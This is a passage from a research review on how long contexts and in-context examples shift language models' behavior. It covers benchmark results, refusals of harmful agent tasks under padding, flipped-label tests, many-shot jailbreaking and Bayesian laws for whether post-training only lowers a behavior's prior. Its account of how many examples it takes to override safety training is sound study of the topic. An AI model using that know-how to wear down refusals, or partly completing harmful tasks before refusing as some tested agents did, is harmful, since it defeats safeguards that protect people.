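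Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and nothing on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. Claude was the exception, losing 68 points on MMLU. However, two of the four rows of results for Claude are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error, so the loss needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment shows that length can hurt a model even when it has all the information it needs, but these models all date from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how much length hurts the best models of 2026.

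The researchers also tried a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant facts, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without any padding, it raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a few points of the gain have nothing to do with length. The rest of the gain came from removing the padding, so the padding had not removed the model's ability to solve the problems.

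### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the longest context at which it still does a given task well, so it depends on the task and on what score counts as doing well.

The separate results for RULER's 13 tests show how much the task matters. These are some of the scores at 64,000 tokens for the Llama-3-8B model that Li and colleagues trained conventionally:

| RULER test | Score (%) |
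|---|---|
| One fact in filler (three versions) | 76.8, 99.4, 67.2 |
| One fact among similar ones (three versions) | 84.2, 31.0, 0.0 |
| Following a chain of variables | 70.4 |
| Picking out the most common words | 7.9 |
| Questions about documents (two sets) | 46.8, 33.6 |

With a pass mark of 80%, the same model has an effective context length of at least 64,000 tokens on one version of a search task and less than 64,000 on another. An average score of 57.3 doesn't accurately describe its performance on either version.

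This model scored 59.1% at the same length on HELMET's questions about retrieved passages. Although the scores date from 2026, they are a poor guide to the leading systems because the model has only eight billion parameters. They do indicate how unevenly length affects different tasks.

Another weakness of many search tests is that the question repeats words from the sentence that answers it. If the text says "the code for the blue door is 4417" and the question asks for the code for the blue door, matching words is enough. NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this overlap. For example, the text might say that a character keeps her boat in Marseille, and the question might ask who has been to France. Du and colleagues cite this line of work for the finding that models retrieve less well when the question and passage share few words. A model can therefore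 have a long effective context for looking up a phrase and a much shorter one for identifying relevant information. The second task is closer to what an agent must do when a warning appears 80,000 tokens back in its record.

### Where in the context the information stands

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. This became a rule of thumb, but it was based on the models of that time.

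Some of the bias remains. Li and colleagues found the same dip in the middle when a conventionally trained Qwen3-4B searched for one fact among similar ones. Their method of training with shifted positions raised accuracy in the middle. On the same kind of search, it raised the Llama model's accuracy from 31.0% to between 82.6% and 88.4%, depending on how they shifted the positions. Training evidently causes much of this weakness and can also reduce it.

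Models also differ in which positions in the context they favor. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave two models from the Llama 2 generation questions along with 28,000 tokens of documents, only one of which held the answer. An automated research system ran the study and wrote most of the paper, and its human authors checked that the results came from real runs. One model answered 72.8% correctly with the documents in random order. Sorting the documents by how much attention each received moved the one with the answer almost to the end and raised the score to 94.8%. The other model, which was extended with YaRN and strongly biased towards recent text, rose from 35.8% to 47.2% after one round of sorting and to 70.7% after five.

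Where the facts appear in the context explains only part of the drop in accuracy as the context gets longer. Du and colleagues put the facts in the two best places, at the very beginning or right beside the question, and accuracy still fell with length.

### Refusals under padding

Padding can cause wrong answers by making a model lose facts. To test whether it also changes conduct, such as which requests a model refuses, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent a harmful task and simulated tools to carry it out. One such task is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart. The researchers used the easiest form of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding for most models. The results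 below are for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model (context window) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (1 million) | Rise from about 5% to about 40% | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast (2 million) | Fall from about 80% | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (128,000) | Dip slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jump near the limit | Falls by 10 points |
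| GPT-5 (400,000) | Stay very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The same padding made one model refuse more and another refuse less. In their summary, Hadeliya and colleagues report that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10%, but in their results they report that it fell to half the original rate.

Neither shift clearly shows a change in how cautious the model is. Grok's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so it did less harm even though it refused less. GPT-4.1-nano lost half its score on harmless tasks while its refusals rose. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of these refusals. For example, a reply saying that the text contains no clear task could be counted as a refusal. With 800,000 tokens of padding, the model refused less often than at 200,000, while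 its abilities kept declining.

DeepSeek's result is more worrying, although the change was small. With contexts of up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks, and it could still complete tasks.

The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that searches for a target's address and then declines to send the threat has already done part of the task. Some agents called one or more tools before they refused. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with the padding, especially for Grok.

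The type of padding also affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, lower with encyclopedia text on a related subject, lower still with random tokens, and lowest with a list of other tasks that it was told to ignore. Padding placed before the task lowered scores less than padding placed after it. The researchers accessed three of the four models through an intermediary service, so a filter outside the model may have caused some refusals.

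*LongSafety* (2025) reports a steady fall in safe answers as contexts grow, but only for Llama 3.1 models. GPT-4o's rate of safe answers dropped sharply with the first 500 words of context and then hardly changed. The experimenters started with the paragraphs most closely related to the unsafe topic and added less related ones to make the context longer, so the added text was not neutral. GPT-4o's pattern looks like a reaction to the presence of such text rather than its length.

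### Instructions and self-description

Length's effect on instruction following is harder to test because long prompts usually contain more instructions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which adherence fell both with longer contexts and with more complex instructions. Complexity alone can lower adherence. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, and adherence had fallen to its lowest level by 80 rules. A test of length therefore has to keep the number of rules fixed.

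Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one rule per conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then continued the conversation without mentioning it again. On average, the models both followed the rule and did the current task in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a follow-up with six of the models, on rules about numbers, format and logic, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. These conversations contain few tokens and their turns are related to the subject, so they do not replace a padding experiment, but they suggest that most recent models still follow one simple rule fairly well after dozens of turns. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 62.4% overall but already failed often at turn 3.

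How a model describes itself may be more sensitive to filler. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which programming language they like best. They scored each answer from 0 to 3, with higher scores for answers closer to those of an assistant that disclaims personal preferences. They compared answers given after real coding sessions, after placeholder Latin of the same length, and with an empty context. After a real session, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points lower than with no context and 0.20 points lower than after the filler. If both comparisons use the same answers, about 30,000 characters of meaningless text account for about 0.48 of the 0.68-point drop.

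That estimate is fragile because the filler also copied the turns of a conversation, so it differed from an empty context in more than length. The scores also came from a single model judge, and four other judges who compared real sessions with filler did not all agree on which scored higher.

Padding is never perfectly neutral, and it can even create the effect an experimenter is looking for. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) first reported that an agent's behavior drifted at 143,000 and 259,000 tokens. A note in the revised version withdraws that interpretation because the repetitive text used as padding had caused the drift. A result is much better evidence for an effect of length if it holds whether the padding is fiction, random tokens or blank space.

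### Forgetting, failing and changing

Suppose a user asks for answers of at most 50 words and, 100,000 tokens later, the model writes 200. The same output could have any of three causes. The model may have lost track of the instruction, it may have picked up a tendency to write longer answers, say because everything else in the context is long-winded, or it may have tried to apply the limit but miscounted.

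One control is to ask the model to state the rule. The question must go into a copy of the conversation, because in the original it would remind the model of the rule. Zhu and Yuan did this for all 79 failures among their 875 scored answers, and in 70 of them (88.6%) the model could state the rule it had just broken. Gemini produced 47 of the failures, but the share is still 84.4% without it.

This rules out the simplest kind of forgetting, in which the model can no longer access the instruction at all, but it does not show that the model's tendency has changed. Asking about the rule directly draws the model's attention to it, which the ordinary request that led to the failure did not do. The model may also remember a rule but be unable to follow it. At turn 50 the models recalled every numerical rule but followed 79.2% of them, and all five failures involved counting within the model's own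 answer. Du and colleagues likewise found that a model could recite the variables in the addition task and still get the sum wrong.

Another control is to repeat the instruction just before the request, which should fix the failure if distance caused it. In Zhu and Yuan's experiment, repeating the rule fully fixed 49 of the 79 failures, partly fixed 18, and had no effect on 12. But repetition can raise compliance for other reasons. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instruction 26% of the time when it appeared in a tool description and 65% when the prompt repeated it. A reminder's effect in a long context therefore has to be compared with its effect in a short one.

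A reminder also interrupts the preceding context, which can help regardless of the reminder's content. Ding and colleagues measured this effect with dummy reminders. After real coding sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 out of 3 on their scale. Adding a short exchange that described it as an assistant without personal preferences and included an example of a terse answer raised the score to 2.91. Exchanges in the same format about unit conversions, note headings or numbered lists raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. Between a quarter and almost half of the improvement therefore came from adding any new exchange.

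Reminders can also have a limited effect. In the simulated conversations of *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models gradually stopped acting like their assigned character. Repeating the full description, or prompting the model to reflect on it, slowed the decline by only 22% to 38%, while instructions about the specific behavior that was slipping slowed it by 87%. If the models had merely lost the description, repeating it should have slowed the decline more. The success of the specific instructions does not prove that the underlying tendency was intact, since a model can follow a direct instruction that goes against its current tendency.

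Another useful comparison is the same context without the instruction. A model that has lost an instruction should behave like one that never received it. If it breaks the rule more often than it does without the instruction, something in the context is pushing it to do so.

Refusals need different controls, because the tendency to refuse comes from training rather than from text in the context that the model could lose track of. The model can still lose track of the request, or of the detail that makes it harmful. To test for this, an experimenter can ask a copy of the agent what its task is and whether the task would hurt anyone, and can check that the agent still completes harmless tasks at the same length. If the agent passes both tests but refuses less often than it did in shorter contexts, a changed tendency becomes the better explanation. Among the agents that Hadeliya and colleagues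 tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to this case, because it stayed competent while its refusals dipped, but they did not ask it what it thought its task was.

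## How many examples does it take to override a trained disposition?

Examples of how to behave, which the padding in those experiments lacked, can change an answer that training had made almost certain, often within a few thousand tokens. The number needed varies widely. In some experiments eight examples are enough to shift many answers, while in others 32 leave the model's behavior almost unchanged.

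Researchers have mostly studied this with harmless tasks, because they can easily find ones where they know the trained answer in advance.

### Examples with the wrong labels

Without examples, a capable model labels "a delight from start to finish" as a positive review. In a flipped-label test, the context contains example reviews with every favorable one labeled negative and every unfavorable one labeled positive. The model then has to label a new review by following either its training or the examples.

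Experimenters score the answers against the true labels. On a task with two labels, a model that ignores the examples keeps its high accuracy, a model that guesses gets 50%, and a model that follows the examples scores close to zero.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave several generations of models 16 examples per label on six two-label tasks. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the correct labels, fell from 90.3% when the examples were labeled correctly to 22.5% when their labels were flipped. Reversing every answer would have lowered accuracy to 9.7%, so the model reversed most of its answers but not all. Small models barely changed. The GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to chance, so the examples disrupted their original answers but did not make them follow the flipped labels.

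A model that doesn't flip its answers to match the examples may have failed to learn the rule, or it may have learned the rule and still followed its training. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning that could conflict with the examples. Small models did much worse with these labels than with ordinary ones, so their failure to flip was partly an inability to learn from the examples.

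Instruction tuning, an early form of post-training, gave a different result on the same test. It raised the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". When the labels were flipped, the untuned PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models' accuracy never fell below guessing. Instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn a rule from examples and, even more, strengthened the tendency that flipped examples have to overcome.

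These models are long out of date, but *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples and a thousand test prompts per dataset and found the same effect of size. Flipped labels affected larger models more than smaller ones, both with and without instruction tuning.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight examples. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns come from the runs with eight flipped examples, and they may not add up to 100% when a task has more than two labels.

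| Task | Accuracy, no examples (%) | Accuracy, eight correct examples (%) | Accuracy, eight flipped examples (%) | Answers that follow the flipped rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, short (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
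| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

The film-review results don't establish whether models of this size can flip their labels, though Krishna Kumar concludes that they cannot. A score near 50% could come from guessing or from following the flipped rule about half the time. Accuracy on these reviews dropped by only 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, so it may well have still been falling when the test stopped.

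On news topics, about 35% of answers matched neither the true label nor the flipped one. As with GPT-3, the old disposition weakened before the model adopted the new rule. For duplicate questions, even flipped examples raised accuracy far above its starting point. The model did so badly without examples that it probably gained more from seeing what the task was than it lost from the wrong labels.

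Small models can learn flipped labels on some tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared attention-based models with state-space models, which carry a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at each token, and with hybrids of the two. On one group of tasks, all the models learned flipped labels, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. The models with attention improved most as the number of examples grew.

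It is less clear that adding examples always overrides a trained disposition completely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that models learned flipped labels to well above chance but then stopped improving, even when given more flipped examples. A conventional learning algorithm would have kept improving. Models learned normal labels fastest, arbitrary labels more slowly, and flipped labels most slowly. If newer models level off in the same way, some trained tendencies would persist no matter how many examples the context contained.

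Fine-tuning a model's weights can work when in-context examples fail. In one test in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to decide whether a list of steps leads back to its starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. In-context examples alone worked very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples.

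### Correct examples against a wrong expectation

Overriding a disposition with examples can also make a model more accurate. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often count two legs in a picture of a three-legged peacock, because nearly every peacock in their training data had two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited images so that one property, such as the number of an animal's legs or the shape of a stop sign, contradicted what a model would have learned in training. They then added correctly labeled examples with other animals or signs to the prompt.

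Sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy on the edited images by 27.2 points and changed its accuracy on ordinary images by only 2.9 points. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were spread more evenly over both kinds of image. So the advantage that larger models had in the flipped-label tests also appears in recent models on a very different task.

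The examples mixed ordinary and edited images where possible, so the models could not succeed by simply contradicting their expectations and had to rely more on the picture. When counting legs, the largest model gained 29.4 points on edited animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones, so its trained expectation had been helping it when that expectation was right.

### A pattern nobody meant to teach

A set of examples can contain patterns that its author never noticed. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested this on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. They labeled every example correctly, but took all the examples with one label from the longest inputs and those with the other from the shortest. A model could learn either the task or the rule that long inputs get one label and short inputs get the other.

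The model learned partly from the examples' content and partly from their length. When Schoch and Ji sorted the test cases by length, accuracy was lower for cases whose length did not match that of the examples with the same label. This bias generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew stronger as the number rose to 32. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between examples with one label and those with the other was enough to produce it.

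The main tests used five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. A separate comparison within one model family, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, showed no consistent effect of size. This differs from the flipped-label results, perhaps because the length pattern doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so even a small model can adopt it.

Schoch and Ji also ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 200 examples with a length bias and then giving it 16 in-context examples with the opposite pattern. The in-context examples countered the trained bias. Real post-training uses far more than 200 examples, but the experiment is a clean test because the researchers knew exactly where the bias came from.

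If someone pastes sixteen past decisions into a prompt as a guide, the model may pick up a coincidental pattern in them along with the intended rule.

### The curve

Most of these tests used a few fixed numbers of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) measured how behavior changes in between, testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 25 different numbers of examples from zero to 128.

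The researchers used sets of statements that fit or do not fit a certain personality. Three of the personalities were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and two held that morality or life has no meaning. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say each statement. Half of the answers that fit a personality are "yes" and half are "no", so a model cannot match it by always agreeing. All the earlier answers in the context fit the personality, and the researchers measured the probability that the next one would too, averaged over 100 random sequences for each setting.

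The probability of matching the personality stayed low with few examples, then rose steeply and leveled off near its maximum. Since 128 such short exchanges fit in an ordinary training window, a model can go from rarely matching a personality to almost always matching it without a long context. Padding could not explain this result either, because it might make the answers more random but would not make them fit one personality so consistently.

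The researchers explain the curve with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. One hypothesis is that the answers come from someone with the personality in question, and the other is that they do not. The prior odds are the ratio of the two probabilities before any examples, and the posterior odds are the ratio afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by how much better the first hypothesis predicts the examples than the second does. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

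log posterior odds = log prior odds + evidence.

In the simplest version, every example fits the personality and counts against the alternative by the same amount, so the evidence for the personality grows in proportion to the number of examples, N. Language models respond more slowly than this because later examples tend to affect them less than early ones.

To allow for this, the researchers assume that the loss on the nth example falls towards a minimum as A/n^α, where A and α are constants and α is between 0 and 1. This is a power law, in which multiplying n by a given factor always has the same proportional effect. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as many examples halve the part of the loss above the minimum. Adding up that part over N examples gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). The full formula is then

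log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where b stands for the log prior odds. The researchers fit b, γ and α to the model's measured behavior. Neither "prior" nor "evidence" refers to a quantity that anyone has found stored inside the model. The exponent is also an addition to Bayes' rule, which would count every independent example in full.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a model shows some behavior 1% of the time without examples, so the prior odds are 1 to 99 and their natural logarithm is about −4.6. Suppose also that γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence equals the square root of N.

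| Examples | Evidence | Log posterior odds | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.0 | −3.6 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.2 | −2.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 3.2 | −1.4 | 19% |
| 21 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 99.9% |

The first five examples add about as much evidence as the next sixteen (2.2 versus 2.3), but they raise the probability by only 8 percentage points, compared with 41 for the next sixteen. The same amount of evidence changes a probability less when it is close to 0% or 100%, so steadily growing evidence produces the steep part of the curve without requiring any sudden change inside the model. A tester who stopped at five examples would see that the behavior was still rare and might wrongly conclude that examples have little effect on it.

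The formula also gives the number of examples at which the behavior becomes more likely than not, N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). In the invented case this is about 21. If the behavior started at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, N* would be about 85, so making the behavior a hundred times rarer would only quadruple the number of examples needed. If every example counted in full, with evidence equal to N, five examples would be enough in the first case and ten in the second.

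### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula together with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations while it runs. They computed this list from the average difference between activations on text that fits the personality and text that does not. In their account, steering changes the prior, so the formula gains a term a·m, where m is the steering strength and a is a fitted constant. As this predicts, the whole curve moved to the left when they steered towards the personality and to the right when they steered away from it.

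The researchers fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behavior at others. Across the five personalities, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation for N* was 0.97.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures predictions for new steering strengths, not for new numbers of examples. It does not show that someone could measure a model with up to 16 examples and forecast what it will do with 128. Many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a curve left out of the fitting often had a close neighbor in the fitted data. Other S-shaped formulas might predict about as well. The correlation for N* is more informative because a developer would want to know the crossing point, but it too depends on having measured similar curves first.

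The researchers repeated the experiment on other models and tasks:

| Model or task | Correlation with measured probabilities |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits that models already show more often, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 |

For N*, the correlation was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula evidently describes more than one model family, though it fit less well when the behavior was common from the start.

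The 70-billion-parameter Llama began to match the personalities after only a few examples, sooner than most of the smaller models. This is consistent with the effect of size in the flipped-label tests and gives no reason to expect larger models to resist examples better. However, this result comes from one model from 2024, and today's leading models differ from it in training as well as size.

The model needed many more examples to follow the flipped sentiment labels than to adopt the personalities, but it did come to follow them. Krishna Kumar used at most eight examples, too few to show this. Besides the initial strength of a disposition, the amount of evidence in each example probably matters. The narcissistic personality appeared later than the others and responded less to steering, and the researchers suggest that its statements gave a weaker signal.

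Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviors whose probability they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so their experiment shows how a disposition changes when it is overridden but not what share of dispositions would be. Their formula also pushes the probability towards 100% as examples accumulate, whatever the prior. It therefore cannot represent a disposition that stops changing halfway, as Kossen and colleagues reported for flipped labels.

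Answering "yes" to a statement about manipulating people is also different from manipulating someone during a task. Yes/no answers make the probabilities easy to measure, but a refusal or an agent's plan consists of many tokens and can change in more than one direction. All the test questions were of the same kind as the examples, so the curves do not show whether the change spreads to unrelated questions.

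### Unwanted behavior in larger models

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that, on the models of that time, the effect of examples of unwanted behavior followed a power law in the number of examples, as ordinary in-context learning did. Developers have since used the same kind of test on newer models. In Anthropic's system card, or pre-release test report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the model gave harmful advice about 25% of the time on one such test, almost the same rate as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3.

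Two models with the same compliance rate at one number of examples could have very different rates at half or twice that number. The rate is also an average over many requests. A 25% rate could come from a model that always complies with a quarter of the requests and never with the rest, or from one that complies with each request a quarter of the time. More examples might make the second model comply regularly but leave most of the first model's refusals intact.

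The same caution applies to the smooth curves for personalities, which average over 100 sequences of examples. Individual sequences may switch more abruptly, and at different points.

### When the examples disagree

In the personality experiments, every example supported the same behavior. Contexts in deployment usually contain a mixture, such as careful and careless answers in the same conversation. The formula's derivation suggests that contrary examples cancel supporting ones, so only the difference between them counts as evidence. If 70% of the examples in the invented case fit the behavior and 30% contradict it, the evidence falls to 0.4 times the square root of N, and the crossing point rises from 21 examples to about 132. With an even split, the probability would stay at 1% however many examples there were.

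These numbers follow from the formula, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test such mixtures. Wei and colleagues did vary the share of flipped labels and found that the accuracy of large models fell as that share rose, which is consistent with the formula. A few good examples among many bad ones may therefore delay a reversal considerably.

Evidence in ordinary prose is harder to count, because one sentence may carry a lot of it and the next none. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered at the end, when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The ratings followed the events and did not climb steadily with the amount of text. Most long conversations are probably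 more like the story than like a list of 128 agreeing answers, but an agent that takes the same shortcut at every step produces a context much closer to the list.

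## Does post-training remove a disposition or only make it less likely at the start?

A chat model that never insults its users may begin to do so after enough examples of an insulting assistant. This shows that examples can bring back a behavior that post-training suppressed, but it doesn't show how post-training suppressed it. Post-training may have made the model less likely to start insulting people without affecting its ability to recognize and continue a pattern of insults. Or it may have damaged that ability. In Bayesian terms, the first change lowers the prior probability of the behavior, and the second weakens the evidence each example provides.

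Post-training can make a model look safe in a short test either by lowering the prior probability of a behavior or by stopping in-context examples from counting as evidence for it. If it only lowers the prior, the model needs more examples before it shows the behavior, but a long enough context can supply them. If the examples no longer count as evidence, adding more will not produce the behavior.

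### A law that separates the prior from the evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, proposed a formula with separate terms for the two changes. Suppose the context holds n examples of one behavior. In the simplest version there are two hypotheses about where they come from, the behavior itself (+) and anything else (−). The probability of one more example of the behavior is then

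[ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)].

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the two hypotheses, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of such an example under the first and second hypothesis. The efficiency coefficient K sets how much one example counts. Bayes' rule alone would make K equal to 1, but real examples consist of many tokens and some carry more information than others, so the researchers fit K to the data. The derivation also treats all examples as identical.

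The formula is a weighted average of P₊ and P₋. The weight on P₊ is the posterior probability of the behavior, and its odds are

(ρ₊/ρ₋) · (P₊/P₋)^(Kn).

Lowering ρ₊ reduces the starting odds, while changing K or the ratio P₊/P₋ changes how fast the odds grow. Lowering P₊ also lowers the level the curve approaches, because even a model that assigns probability 1 to the first hypothesis produces the behavior only with probability P₊.

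As an invented example, let P₊ be 0.8, P₋ 0.2 and K 0.1, so that each example in the context multiplies the odds by 4^0.1, or about 1.15. The table gives the posterior probability of the behavior for a prior of 1% and for three changes post-training might make. In the fourth column, each example carries half as much evidence, so it multiplies the odds by only 2^0.1.

| Examples | Prior 1% | Prior cut to 0.01% | Evidence halved | No evidence left |
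|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.2% | 4% | 1% |
| 33 | 49% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 91% | 9% | 24% | 1% |
| 66 | 99% | 48% | 49% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 1% |

Cutting the prior a hundredfold moves the halfway point from 33 examples to 66. Halving the evidence from each example moves it to almost exactly the same place, so a developer cannot tell from the halfway point alone which change took place. The two changes can be distinguished by plotting the log odds of the behavior against the number of examples. A lower prior makes the behavior much rarer at the start but leaves the slope of the line unchanged, while weaker evidence leaves the starting rate at 1% and halves the slope.

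A test without in-context examples measures only the left end of such a curve. On that test, the model with the lower prior would appear a hundred times safer than the model in the last column, although only the latter would still avoid the behavior in a long context.

How much a lower prior helps also depends on how evidence accumulates. In this law, evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. In the earlier example based on the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, it grows only as the square root of n, and the same cut in the prior moves the halfway point from 21 examples to 85. Either way, pushing the halfway point beyond 1,000 examples would require an extremely low prior, about 10⁻⁶⁰ under the proportional rule and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the square-root rule.

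### Toy models with a known prior

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models trained from scratch, because they knew the true prior for these models. They generated the training text in equal shares from five hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emit symbols that depend on the current state. The researchers then filled the context with short sequences from one process and measured how well the model predicted the last symbol of the next sequence.

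The models had 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. Those with one or two layers didn't learn from the context at all. For the others, the fitted priors were roughly equal across the five processes, as they should be. This is a useful check because a formula can fit a curve well even when its parameters are meaningless.

The researchers then imitated post-training in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the models further on text from just one of the five processes. A small amount of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other processes mostly intact. Past a certain amount, which was greater for larger models, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favored process. With enough fine-tuning, the P values changed too, so even in this setting, the claim that only the prior changes holds just for light training.

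The second method was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of post-training that raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The preferred outputs came from the favored process and the rejected ones from the other four. DPO changed the P values of all five processes. It lowered the favored process's value too, which can happen because DPO optimizes only the relative probability of the two outputs. As DPO went on, the curves changed shape until none of the formulas the researchers tried fitted them well. Whether post-training changes more than the prior therefore depends on the method as well as the amount.

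### Llama before and after post-training

For real models the true prior is unknown, so the Bayesian law can be judged only by how well it fits the data. Arora and colleagues tested seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on commonsense questions, logic problems, three of the personality tests that Bigelow and colleagues later used, and harmful requests with compliant answers. On average, the Bayesian law's error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.4% and 16.8% for two power laws.

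The errors are too close for the fit to favor the Bayesian account, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Their law predicted the toy models' curves best from the first 5% of the data, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the better power law. But with the first 10%, the same power law was slightly more accurate on average across the five model sizes.

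The law also fit worst on harmful requests, where accuracy matters most. For Llama 3.1 8B, its error was about 2% on the personality tests but 19% on harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was 121%, so the typical error was larger than the average probability it was predicting. The measure was also rough. It was the probability that the answer opens with a fixed phrase agreeing to help, but a model could open with that phrase and give nothing harmful, or comply without using it.

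The most direct evidence on post-training comes from comparing Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only been pretrained, with the Instruct version. Instruct had a lower fitted prior for harmful answers and for the three dark personalities, but its posterior for them still rose with more examples until it leveled off. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them.

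The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this model, but the second half is harder to reconcile with the other fitted values. The personality rows have two values of P because the researchers fitted answers that match the personality together with answers that don't.

| Test | K, Base | K, Instruct | P, Base | P, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
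| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

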